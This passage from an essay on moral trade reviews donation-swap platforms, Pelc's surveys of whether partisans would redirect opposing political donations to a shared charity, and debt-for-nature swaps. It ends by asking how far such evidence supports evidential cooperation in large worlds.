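A real difference in effectiveness might be harder to handle. If one side achieves twice as much per dollar, a fair deal would cancel two of the other side's dollars for each of its own, but the weaker side may not want to accept that ratio because doing so would admit that it is less effective. The donations may also have effects that don't offset each other. Planned Parenthood, for example, provides many services besides lobbying for abortion rights, and a pro-life group's spending does not cancel these out.

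Tomasik also mentions the suggestion that people give to political causes partly to show which side they are on. A donor who wants to display loyalty loses the chance to do so by sending the money to Oxfam instead, even if the political donation would have had no effect on policy. This would explain why donors might turn down a deal that looks good when we count only its effects on the two campaigns.

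At least one attempt failed before donors could accept or refuse. Pelc's *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* describes RePledge, a platform that a UCLA tax law professor planned for the 2012 US presidential election. The Federal Election Commission eventually approved it, but it never opened because it lacked funds. Its founder put the cost at $2 million, mostly for a system to process credit card payments.

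Pelc reports that the two parties raised $2.75 billion in the 2024 election. The platform would have cost less than 0.1% of that, but its founder would have had to find the money, while the benefits would have gone to donors and charities. A deal can therefore be worthwhile for everyone who takes part and still not happen because nobody pays to set it up.

### What political opponents say they would accept

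Pelc also asked Americans whether they would make such deals. In his first survey, of 2,244 people in 2024, he asked them to imagine having $100 for a cause on their own side while someone called Taylor had $100 for the opposing side. Both could instead give their money to a charity that the respondent had chosen from a children's hospital, an animal shelter and a conservation group. Eighty-six per cent agreed to the deal when the causes were Democratic and Republican, and 73 per cent did when they were pro-choice and pro-life.

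He then asked for people's main reason to hesitate, including those who had agreed.

| Main concern | Party donations | Abortion donations |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor may not keep the deal | 27% | 23% |
| People should not make deals over political or moral beliefs | 14% | 17% |
| My side uses money more effectively | 12% | 14% |
| I would be betraying my beliefs | 4% | 12% |
| None of these | 43% | 34% |

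Distrust was the most common concern, although Tomasik does not list it. A platform that collected both donations before passing them on would remove much of this distrust. It would not help people who feel they would be betraying their beliefs, a concern that was three times as common over abortion as over party politics.

Some people who read a short description of vote trading in Congress before answering became less willing to make a deal. Pelc had expected the opposite, because the description presented such trades as normal. The effect was concentrated among people who judged actions by duties and rules, and disappeared among those who judged them by consequences. He suggests that mentioning political deals may have reminded people of their objections to trading on matters of principle.

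#### A tougher test

Pelc ran a second survey of 2,139 Democrats and Republicans in the last days of the 2024 presidential campaign, with public parks as the shared cause. This time 83 per cent agreed, including 78 per cent of strong partisans and 88 per cent of moderates. It made almost no difference whether the opponent was described as moderate or strongly committed.

Pelc had predicted that strong partisans would be less willing to trade and that people would be more willing to trade with a strongly committed opponent. Neither prediction follows from his formula for the gains. Suppose a Democrat values a dollar to her own party at γ, a dollar to the other party at −γ, and a dollar to parks at α. If each side gives $100 to its own party, the gifts cancel out for her, as in Ord's gun control case. If both send the money to parks instead, she gains 200α, however strongly she or her opponent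 feels about politics.

The formula does imply that strong partisans are more tempted to cheat. If the Democrat gives to her party while her opponent keeps the deal, she gets 100γ + 100α, which exceeds the 200α she would get by keeping it whenever γ is greater than α. Strong partisans may have refused more often because they expected their opponents to cheat, or because they disliked dealing with them. Telling people that the other side had agreed to the deal did not significantly improve their attitudes towards it.

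#### What the answers leave open

These results are encouraging, but respondents were spending imaginary money and could not lose anything if Taylor cheated. They also had no way to say that they would redirect their own $100 whatever Taylor did. Someone who would rather support a children's hospital than a political party has a reason to agree even without a trade. This is less likely to explain the second survey, where Pelc chose parks because he expected people to feel less strongly about them. A real platform would also have to attract people who already give to political causes, and they may hold stronger views than most of his respondents.

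### Deals that governments make

Some compromises between people with different priorities happen on a large scale. In 1987, the environmental group Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount, and in return Bolivia established protected areas in the Amazon. Pelc counts more than 140 similar swaps since then. He also describes the Amazon Fund, through which Norway and other wealthy countries pay to reduce deforestation in Brazil. Brazilians may value the forest too, but poorer people have more pressing uses for the land.

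Pelc suggests that modern trade agreements contain similar bargains. A rich country offers access to its market, and a poorer one accepts the labour or environmental standards that the rich country's voters care about. Critics see such standards as a way to protect domestic industries from cheap imports. Both could be true of the same agreement, so its existence doesn't show how much of the gain is moral.

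In these cases, the parties are few and easy to identify, and they can write down what each has to do. They also care about different things to different degrees, so they don't have to find a third cause as the gun control donors did. Pelc argues that political polarisation makes such deals harder within a country, because as opinions on more issues line up with party loyalty, fewer issues matter a great deal to one side and hardly at all to the other.

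We can't learn much about how often compromise succeeds by counting visible deals and fights. Tomasik points out that animals may settle contests peacefully more often than we notice, because we pay attention to the fights. The same could be true of people. But trades that nobody proposed are even harder to see, since they appear in no record of deals or disputes.

### Agents who never interact

None of these studies tests evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), where agents never communicate. ECL therefore gets little support from the high efficiency that people reached by talking, or from the debt swaps, where each side could see whether the other had done its part.

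The sealed-offer experiments without communication come closer. Their participants faced many equilibria and often ended up near the simplest and most efficient one. This gives some support to Treutlein's hope that similar agents could arrive at the same simple rule for choosing a compromise. But the participants in Possajennikov and Saran's experiment failed to find the efficient equilibrium, even though they could adjust their offers from round to round. Agents in ECL never find out what the others did, so they can't correct a poor first guess this way.

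In most of the laboratory studies, the experimenters also chose the values and measured them in money. Each player's value was usually independent of the others', whereas agents who decide alike may tend to share values. Pelc's respondents had real moral disagreements, but he asked them about hypothetical deals and did not measure how much either side would gain. We therefore cannot infer from the laboratory percentages how much agents with different moral values would gain or lose in a real compromise, even if they could meet.
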